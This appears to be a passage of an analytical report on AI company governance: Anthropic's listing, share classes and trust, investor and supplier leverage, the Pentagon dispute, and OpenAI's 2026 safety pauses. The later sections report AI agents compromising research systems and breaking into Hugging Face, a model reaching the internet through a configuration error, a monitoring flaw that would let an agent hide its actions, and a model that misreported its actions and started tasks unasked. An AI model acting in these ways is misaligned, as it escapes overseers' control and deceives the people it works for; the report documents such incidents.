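The override appears to have survived the listing in a new form. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through Class E stock, and each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic presumably wanted people who had already committed money to charity to have the say over the trust. Press coverage of the prospectus doesn't give the threshold for overruling the trust.

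The founders' votes probably matter most to the result. If their Class F share counts towards the threshold, the seven founders hold about 61% of the vote, including their own Class A shares. If the threshold were 75%, they would need another 14 percentage points, roughly a third of the remaining votes. Outside investors, with less than 39% between them, could not reach even a majority without the founders.

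In a paper published in May 2026, before the founders' share appeared in Anthropic's drafts, Fried and Reiter argued that the kill switch protects investors from over-cautious trustees. If the founders must now agree before anyone can use it, investors have that protection only when the founders side with them.

### Five classes of stock at the listing

The prospectus divides votes and profits among five classes of stock. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes what happens to two of those classes when the founders' control ends.

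| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | After the founders' control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and most investors | General matters, with 49.9% in total | Elects three directors without the founders' share |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% | Anthropic takes it back for nothing |
| T | The trust | The majority of the board | Still elects that majority |
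| N | Mainly Amazon and Google | Only what the law requires | No change reported |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | Anthropic takes it back for nothing |

The founders' control has no fixed end date, but it ends about 18 months after the number of founders in Founder LLC falls below three. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) incorrectly gives this period as about three years. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but is not a member of the LLC and has no part in its vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

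Ordinary stockholders can do little if Anthropic's management fails. They can't win an election against four founders who agree. When the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their share of the vote generally follows the votes of the Class A holders, and stockholders can still sue directors who breach their duties. The Los Angeles Times therefore slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that stockholders can do "nothing".

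The prospectus also allows for a time when the trust no longer holds its share. Anthropic told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to KSL. If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the charter's public benefit provisions would still require directors to balance the mission against profit, but the new holder could appoint directors who gave the mission very little weight.

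These terms would make Anthropic hard to buy against its founders' wishes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the company's warning that they could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt to vote directors out. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, law professor Stavros Gadinis compares this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that, in Gadinis's view, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors can consider more than price, so Anthropic's could lawfully accept $500bn from a buyer who promised six months' testing rather than $510bn from one who did not.

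### The seventh director

Most reports say that the trust elects and removes a majority of the board. HeadTopics says that the trust elects three directors directly and nominates a fourth, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that fourth director. HeadTopics isn't a strong source, and it rounds the founders' 50.1% to 51%, but thezvi also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. HeadTopics and the other reports can both be right, because only the trust can nominate someone for the fourth seat, although the committee can refuse the nominee.

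HeadTopics expects the founders to control that committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. A board normally appoints its own committees by majority vote, so the seventh director might help choose the committee members who can later block her removal.

The seventh director's vote could decide the hypothetical case. Suppose the trust's three directors want to hold the model back for six months and the three elected by stockholders want to release it. If the seventh director sides with release, the trustees can't change the result by replacing their own three directors. They would have to replace her, and they need the committee to do that.

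An empty seat would also favour release in most cases. If six directors split evenly, a motion to hold the model back fails, and the executives can go ahead with the planned launch. However, if Anthropic relies on the marginal-risk argument, the release needs the board's approval, and a tied vote would stop it.

### The safety and risk committee, and a slower board

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL names Narasimhan and Liddell as its members. Both came to the board through the trust, and neither made his career in AI research. Narasimhan does know the drug industry, where companies routinely spend years testing a product before they may sell it. The committee has only two members, so it can't decide anything unless they agree. Nothing reported about its powers suggests it can halt a release by itself, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, so it probably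 advises the full board.

Once the founders' share has gone, the board will split into three groups that serve three-year terms. Many companies once used this arrangement to deter hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly abandoned it this century because yearly elections make directors more responsive to stockholders. At Anthropic, it would replace some of the protection that the founders' votes had given.

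A staggered board can protect a long safety delay, though it would equally protect a director who ignored the safety staff. If a director voted for an unpopular six-month hold in the first year of her term, the hold would be over, and its results perhaps known, long before she faced an election. By then, thezvi thinks, the trust would be running the company, since the founders would no longer have the votes to oppose it.

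### If the trustees and the founders disagree

The Los Angeles Times finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had stopped caring about safety and tried to use their majority to correct them. The trustees can block a release themselves only when Anthropic relies on the marginal-risk argument and so needs their approval. To delay any other release, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace three of them with people more willing to order the delay and then persuade the seventh director.

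The founders could respond in several ways. They could use their influence on the nominating committee to keep the seventh director in place. They could ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust. This might happen quickly if the staff were about to lose money, but slowly if many of them agreed with the trustees. The founders could also threaten to leave. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had a clear legal majority but lost within five days because the staff would not work for them.

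Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He had some reason for confidence, because OpenAI's directors served a charity and could disregard investors, whereas Anthropic's directors have to weigh stockholders' financial interests, and the trustees can act only through the directors. But four directors can still vote to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Israel could fairly have said only that such a vote was less likely than at OpenAI, because more people would have to agree to it and some of them would need the founders' approval to keep their seats.

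### Is the trust too weak?

Because of the same features, other critics think the trust will rarely restrain the company. Gadinis believes it can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects competition, particularly from Chinese open-source models with fewer restrictions, to test the company's caution. She also describes an echo chamber in Silicon Valley, where leaders sincerely believe their work benefits humanity and so may not ask how to measure the benefit.

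Her second point applies to Anthropic's defence of its founders. The draft prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times reports. But a trust meant to check the founders adds little if outsiders must first assume that the founders don't need checking. The founders may still be as well equipped as the prospectus claims, since they left OpenAI together, have pledged most of their wealth, and understand the technology better than any trustee.

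Anthropic's better argument for the override is that the trustees themselves might go wrong. They answer to nobody outside the trust and choose their own successors, so a few poor choices could let careless or eccentric people control a majority of the board for years. An override held by founders and employees who have pledged shares to charity is safer for the mission than one held by investment funds. But those founders and employees could still overrule the trust, and they would lose more money from a delay than anyone else at the company.

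The Legal 500 describes the trust and the founders as constraints on each other, since the trust picks the board and the founders control the stockholder vote. If the company were being sold, both constraints would help protect the mission, because a reckless buyer would need the support of both groups. In a dispute over a model that the founders want to release, the founders' control of that vote mostly limits the trust.

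### Can mission guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, and add that they may also do too much. They trace the use of guardians to three beliefs: that a company should serve society as well as its owners, that directors chosen by investors won't do this, and that people who answer to nobody will. They doubt the third because a guardian has neither a boss nor a financial reason to do the job well. A company can tie a manager's bonus to profit, but nobody can write a formula for benefit to humanity. They warn of "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also set back the mission they were protecting.

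Their main case is the failed attempt by Ben & Jerry's directors to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. The directors guarded the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. The dispute began in 2021, when Anuradha Mittal chaired the board. It led to three legal proceedings between the directors and Unilever and brought in an activist investor. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, where the directors' decisions could no longer hurt the rest of its business.

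The case supports the claim that guardians can cost investors money, but it is weaker evidence that they had too much power. The directors could announce that the licence would lapse, yet Unilever could give the licensee everything it needed to keep selling, and did. Directors with full control of the company would have harmed investors and got what they wanted, while directors with no power would have done neither. Investors were harmed and the directors still didn't get what they wanted because the directors could start a dispute that Unilever had the power to end. Anthropic's division of power between trustees and founders is similar in some ways.

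Two failures are also too few to show how often such arrangements fail. Even if only three in ten failed, two picked at random would both be failures about one time in eleven. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked for two decades without a public rupture. Unilever's market value could also have fallen for other reasons during a dispute that lasted years.

OpenAI is a doubtful second case. Fried and Reiter say that the directors dismissed Altman apparently at least in part because they thought the safety mission required it. The later testimony suggests they did so more because they had lost trust in what he told them, and boards of ordinary companies dismiss chief executives for that too. The mission still matters, because directors who served stockholders would have hesitated longer before risking a company worth about $86bn. But if candour was the main reason,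 the episode is less an example of guardians sacrificing profit for safety than of directors acting without preparing the staff.

The choice of comparisons affects the result. Mission-driven bodies control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but Fried and Reiter leave out these companies because they have no outside investors. Fried and Reiter also set Hershey and Novo Nordisk apart because the charities that control them depend on the companies' profits. That distinction is reasonable but one of degree, because a charity that needs profits can still cost investors money when a community or a public official has other priorities. In 2002 Hershey's trust called off a sale of the company after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop it, and other stockholders lost the premium they had hoped for.

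This distinction also applies to the two AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake has moved it closer to the position of Novo Nordisk's foundation. Anthropic's trustees have no stake, so by Fried and Reiter's reasoning they are more likely than the OpenAI Foundation to impose a delay that investors hate. Only the override and the founders' votes could stop them. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Anthropic's founders gave themselves a controlling vote within months of that prediction. This is consistent with it, but founders of technology companies often do the same where there is no such trust.

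### What buyers accepted at $83 a share

Fried and Reiter warn investors that shares in companies with guardians are risky. The public still bought shares in Anthropic, one such company, on 19 November 2026. The offering of about 980 million shares at $83 raised roughly $81bn, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The shares closed just above $97, up 17%, on a day when the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows.

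In the draft that The Straits Times describes, Anthropic warned these buyers of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". According to NDTV Profit, the company also said that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. A stockholder who sues over a six-month delay will find it hard to argue that Anthropic hid the possibility. She keeps her other rights, because the warnings don't excuse directors who are careless or disloyal.

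The price doesn't show how much buyers expected the mission to cost them. Suppose one investor believes the shares would be worth $100 under an ordinary charter, but values them at $90 because she expects the trust and the founders to cause safety delays. Another investor expects no delays and values the shares at $90 for other reasons. Both would place the same order at $83. There is also no otherwise identical company with an ordinary charter for comparison, and many buyers were probably thinking about revenue, which had grown from $4.6bn in all of 2025 to more than $16bn in the first half of 2026.

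Some investors may have concluded that the warnings meant little. In thezvi's view, the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and makes clear that Anthropic won't slow the development of frontier models unless the whole industry does. An investor who read it that way accepted the trust because she didn't expect it to do much, and she could quickly change her mind about it after the first long delay.

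Kreps says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The share price on the day Anthropic announced a safety delay would be better evidence than the offer price, but still hard to interpret. If the shares fell by 10%, part of the fall would reflect lost sales and part what investors had just learned about how dangerous the model was.

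## How investors, suppliers and staff press a company without a board seat

An investor who dislikes a safety delay can refuse to buy more shares, even without a vote. A cloud company can offer its scarce chips to another customer, and an engineer can resign. Each has informal leverage, the power to withhold something a company needs. Weiss (2026) argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that this leverage can matter as much as board seats.

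Leverage makes one of the directors' choices more expensive but leaves the decision with them. It differs from a vote, which helps decide who runs the company, and from a legal duty, which lets a court hold directors to account. Directors may lawfully take the added expense into account, because a company that holds back a model still has to pay its staff and suppliers. How much leverage someone has depends mainly on how much it would cost to replace them.

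### Money in stages

A company that raises money in rounds depends more on its investors as its cash runs down, and they can make an earlier release a condition of investing again. The company can look for money elsewhere, but Weiss points out that new investors may take an existing investor's refusal to invest as a bad sign.

A company that many investors want to fund has less to fear from investor pressure. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a guide to AI funding terms by the law firm Goodwin, reports that some founders have narrowed their investors' vetoes. For example, an investor might be able to block a sale only if the sale would return less than an agreed multiple of the money invested. Founders who can win that concession can probably also refuse to promise a release date. But they could lose that bargaining power after a serious accident, when a long delay might be most necessary.

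### Suppliers who own shares

In 2023 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for both money and computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites an interview in which Altman said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

Weiss notes that large technology companies often invest for reasons other than the return on their shares, such as getting early access to a model or selling more cloud computing. A safety delay could postpone both. But Anthropic has to pay its suppliers agreed amounts no matter how little computing it uses, so they have less reason to object to a delay.

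Cutting off a customer can also hurt the supplier. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's custom chips. Amazon would damage its own chip business and the value of its Anthropic shares if it stopped supplying the company. Anthropic also buys computing from Google and Microsoft, which gives it alternatives that OpenAI lacked in 2023.

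### Staff and founders

*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from the wrong people. The companies limited the power of ordinary stockholders but gave shares to employees and suppliers they couldn't do without, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Employees who earn only a salary usually want their employer to be stable, but those with valuable shares may prefer a riskier plan with a larger possible payoff, especially if they could easily find another job. A sale of OpenAI employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80bn, up from $29bn a year earlier.

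Suppose an engineer has $5m of shares and a safety delay lowers their price by 4%. She loses $200,000 on paper. If the delay also cancels a planned share sale, she can't turn any of her shares into cash, which may bother her more. A board could reduce opposition to a delay by letting the sale go ahead, provided it told the buyers about the delay.

Founders can be even harder to replace. Investors often back a young company because of its founders, and a founder who threatens to leave over a safety policy can endanger the company as much as a fund that stops paying. Founders can also use this leverage to protect a delay that investors dislike.

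Soon after Altman's dismissal and return, the law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his colleagues showed that a company's safety rules don't bind its staff once they work for someone else. According to Matteo Gatti's review on Jotwell, Tallarita compared the offer to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

Tallarita also expected a company that strictly ruled out pursuing profit to raise less money than one with vaguer rules. Anthropic's listing is consistent with that. Investors paid $81bn for its shares despite the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic's rules leave it very unclear how much profit the trust could make them give up. Tallarita wants companies to keep experimenting with their boards, but thinks the most extreme dangers need government controls like those on nuclear weapons.

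### After a listing

Stockholders in a listed company can sell at any time, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares. It can also attract a takeover. *Amoral Drift* sets out Hart and Zingales's argument that a bidder can win even when stockholders dislike its plans. Suppose a cautious company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to drop its safety testing offers $110. A small stockholder may dislike the plan, but her few shares won't decide the result, so she might as well take the extra $10. If enough stockholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who expect this may drop the testing themselves to keep the share price up.

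Anthropic's founders have enough votes to stop such a bid. The listing also made the company less dependent on its next funding round, at least for a while. But the $81bn it raised is less than a third of the $252bn it has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing.

### Would investors carry out a threat?

Weiss uses an example to show why even well-meaning directors may give in to an investor. In it, the people in charge of a company care only about society's interests and could add a safety feature that makes the product worth 10 more to society. The company's only investor threatens to stop funding it unless it releases the product at once. Without the money the company would close, which would be worth nothing to society.

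| Product's value to society without the feature | With the feature | Response to the threat | What society loses because of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Let the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the directors release a less safe product because they think it is better than no product. According to Weiss, only directors determined to avoid risk whatever the consequences could resist all such pressure, and they would also block products that do more good than harm.

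The example assumes that the investor would let the company close. An investor with 10% of the $500bn developer in the invented case would lose $2bn from the six-month hold, but $10bn if withdrawing its funding cut the developer's value by a fifth. Directors who know this can reasonably doubt the threat. They should worry more about investors who don't yet own shares, since those investors can refuse to buy any without losing money.

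Weiss shows that investors could use their leverage against safety, but not how often they do. The best-known cases at OpenAI concern other demands. Microsoft wanted Altman back, and SoftBank wanted a change in how investors shared the profits. A demand to release an unsafe model might never become public, and an executive might hurry a release without being asked because she expects investors to complain.

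### SoftBank's condition for OpenAI

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40bn in OpenAI, and planned to pass $10bn of that to other investors. The deal valued OpenAI at $260bn before the new money. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out a first payment of $10bn in April and a second in December, which would be up to $30bn if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" and $10bn otherwise. A waterfall is the set of rules for who gets paid from a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit. OpenAI's included the caps on investors' profits.

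OpenAI had until the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances. If it missed the deadline, it could look for other investors to make up the difference, according to Fortune (2025). If it had needed to replace $20bn and new investors had insisted on a 20% discount to SoftBank's price, it would have had to give them shares worth $25bn at that price, costing existing owners about $5bn. The cost could have been much higher if other large investors had also refused to accept the caps.

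OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns when it reorganised in October 2025, but its nonprofit kept control. SoftBank still paid the remaining $22.5bn on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. By then SoftBank had invested $30bn and owned about 11% of OpenAI, and other investors had added $11bn.

SoftBank's condition therefore changed how OpenAI would share its profits, but left the nonprofit and its safety committee able to stop a release. Removing the caps on investors' profits has an uncertain effect on safety. Investors can now gain more if a risk proves profitable. But Weiss argues that capped investors have less reason to give up money today for a larger return later, which might have made them less patient with safety work.

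A payment that depended on releasing a model by a certain date would be a more direct threat to safety. In the invented case, a board that stood to lose $20bn of funding by waiting six months would have a strong reason to release the model. Before signing the funding agreement, the board could protect itself by insisting that a safety delay would extend the deadline.

Gatti asks who would represent society when lawyers write a company's rules, since those lawyers usually work for managers or investors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California represented society at OpenAI, but only because it had started as a charity.

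### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms barred military customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court ruling.

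President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth said every government contractor would have to stop using Claude in any part of its business. Anthropic disputed his power to require this.

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200m, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the supply-chain label put much more at risk. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that annual revenue was running at about $19bn, some 80% of it from business customers. Losing a tenth of those business sales would have cost Anthropic about $1.5bn a year. The company warned of billions in lost business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

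### What Anthropic's investors wanted

Investors told Anthropic's executives that they supported the company but wanted it to find a solution with the Pentagon, according to Reuters. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials when he should have cultivated them, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq discussed possible solutions with other investors, and some investors contacted people they knew in the Trump administration. The investors mainly wanted to avoid a ban that would reach Anthropic's other customers. Reuters did not report that any investor had told Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms.

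A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia sent a letter of concern about the supply-chain label, but it didn't name Anthropic. Albergotti reported that Anthropic's most prominent backers were publicly silent. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to Mathews (2026) in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Amazon also does business with the government, which gave it a reason to stay out of the dispute.

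Mathews spoke to six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it, but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer limits. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the refusal to help the business overall, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. These were smaller investors, and Mathews expected the largest ones to have more influence.

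### The court rulings

On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that the company won four of its five claims.

Anthropic lost a separate case in Washington on 25 September. A federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's use of a different law, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law was about what the company does, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks.

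Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's order still blocks the wider designation (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse wrote that the court would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

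### Staff and customers who favour restraint

Anthropic was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors when the dispute began. The reasoning in *Amoral Drift* implies that those employees should have wanted a quick settlement. But some investors told Reuters that Amodei couldn't be seen to give in without alienating a core group of employees. This evidence is second-hand, and Anthropic may attract people who care unusually strongly about safety. Still, it suggests that staff with valuable shares don't always put the share price first.

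AI company staff also called for restraint in a July 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter is much easier than giving up money or a job, so the letter doesn't prove that the signatories would accept a costly delay, but it gives directors some reason to hope that their engineers would stay through one. In 2023, by contrast, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

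Anthropic's refusal attracted some customers. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and the company reported a record number of sign-ups. One investor told Mathews that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. Business customers have reason to agree, since a model's serious mistakes can cost them more than the model saves.

Later sales are harder to interpret. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2bn, up from $2.5bn a year earlier, according to Andrew Moran's report on the listing. The refusal didn't stop the company from growing, but sales were already rising quickly before it. Turning down a contract worth 1% of revenue is also a much smaller sacrifice than holding back the main model for six months, during which customers who admired Anthropic in March might still switch to a rival.

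### Paying people to be cautious

*Amoral Drift* suggests changing what staff and investors earn from a risky decision. A company could give employees more shares after three years if it met its safety goals, and fewer if it had accidents. Someone would have to measure safety, though, and a board that had lost interest in it could set easy targets. *Amoral Drift* favors having an outside body like Anthropic's trust do the measuring. A bigger problem is that some harm might appear long after the three years.

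A company could also borrow money that it would not have to repay if it met agreed social goals, and use that cash instead of shares to pay staff and suppliers. In the invented case, a lender who forgave $14bn of debt in return for the hold would cover the stockholders' net loss. The hold would save outsiders an expected $60bn, so together they could afford to fund this, but they have no practical way to organise it. *Amoral Drift* doubts that a private company could find enough investors willing to lend on such terms. A listed company could ask many more people, but they too would have to value the social goals enough to give up repayment.

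## Safety delays in 2026: who decided and what followed

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back a model or part of its training for safety reasons. The facts that matter about each delay are what the company held back and for how long, who decided, whether any investor publicly took a side, and what happened to the company's funding or share price afterwards. OpenAI has published the most about its delays, but very little about who ordered them.

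### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI's first stop was an emergency shutdown of a service it used for training, after it discovered on 20 July that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face a week earlier. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold for longer. Work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

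On 7 August OpenAI separately slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model that it thought might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered the news, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. Astra came out in early September, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. The delay to its development and release lasted about four weeks from the August announcement.

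OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The new monitoring will be a continuing expense because it adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use.

### The September pause

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI says it has closed.

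OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year. An agent could have used one of them to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A director judging whether 11 days had been long enough would have had to rely largely on OpenAI's own tests.

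### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and expected to go into ChatGPT and its coding tool, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The new model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, and Jain described a trade-off between stopping a model from giving up too easily and keeping it within its limits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

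In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra also misreported its own actions more often than the previous version and sometimes started tasks without asking the user, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. InfoCity adds that the September training pause didn't cover Astra, and that OpenAI plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base, which means much of the money it spent on training may not be lost.

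Customers also had other new models to use. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

This is the 2026 delay most like the invented case, because OpenAI had a launch date and gave it up after seeing the test results. But a model that misleads users about its work is also a poor product, so a director who cared only about sales could have voted the same way.

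### Who decided at OpenAI

Neither of OpenAI's two long statements on the summer pauses mentions its board, the Safety and Security Committee or an investor. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman presented the August pause as keeping a promise to act if models' capabilities grew faster than the company's ability to make them safe. Jain gave the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with that decision but calls it "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

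The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that Kolter, who chairs the committee, wouldn't say in November 2025 whether it had ever had to halt a release, citing confidentiality. In May 2026, before any of the summer's pauses, he testified that the committee had formally requested two delays. The committee oversees how OpenAI applies its framework, so its members probably reviewed the decision to release Astra. There is no public record of whether they asked for any of the summer's pauses or heard about them afterwards.

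Staff can order the shortest pauses themselves. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. No board could meet that quickly, so the directors' role is to approve the rule and ask how often staff use it.

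The directors also depend on staff for their information, so a dispute about one team matters. In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied closing the team, but the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper and the company agree that separate leaders now handle subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain.

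Constantin is concerned that no single team now sees every risk together. Jain could still combine the separate findings for the committee, but the committee would then get its overall view mainly from Jain. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the Financial Times also reported that three senior people had recently left, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke. OpenAI reportedly described the reorganisation as "streamlining" before a stock market listing. If that is accurate, preparing for the listing may have changed how OpenAI handles safety information even though no investor asked for the change.

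### OpenAI's listing and its smaller funding round

On 11 September Altman told Fortune that the state of AI safety made this an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to list its shares, and that the company felt no pressure to do so. Asked whether the listing would come in 2026 or 2027, he said "not 2026" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

Safety was probably not the only reason Altman ruled out an early listing. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told staff in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if business kept improving. Financial Express (2026) reports that the operating loss had grown from $9.3bn in the first quarter to $12.3bn in the second, while revenue rose only from $5.7bn to $6.7bn, and that this disappointed shareholders. An early listing therefore looked unlikely even before Altman's statement. A private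 company also doesn't have to explain each safety incident to the stock market while it is still investigating.

Waiting could still cost OpenAI money. Amazon agreed in March to invest $50bn, but $35bn of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the $157bn is in Singapore dollars). This is the clearest known case of an investor making funding conditional on an event that a safety delay might postpone. Amazon may have wanted only a way to sell its shares, but the condition gives OpenAI's directors a reason to list the company even if they think it isn't ready.

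OpenAI instead sought at least $30bn from private investors at a valuation of $1.4tn. By 6 November it had received about $11bn at a valuation of $1.25tn, with more expected, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, puts the round at $15bn. If OpenAI was worth $1.4tn, the investors who paid $11bn got shares worth about $12.3bn, at the existing owners' expense.

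The delays don't seem to have caused the lower price. Hindustan Times attributes it to a fall in AI shares, worry about spending on data centres, and the prospect of new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections. Over the same period, would-be buyers also cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from $1.5tn to between $1.2tn and $1.3tn, a fall of 13% to 20%, while OpenAI's valuation was 11% below its target.

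*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives higher starting valuations for both companies, but OpenAI's again fell by less, 17% against Anthropic's 25%. If investors had been punishing OpenAI for its pauses and shelved model, its valuation should have fallen by more than Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had also paused some work and its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

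### Anthropic's changing promises

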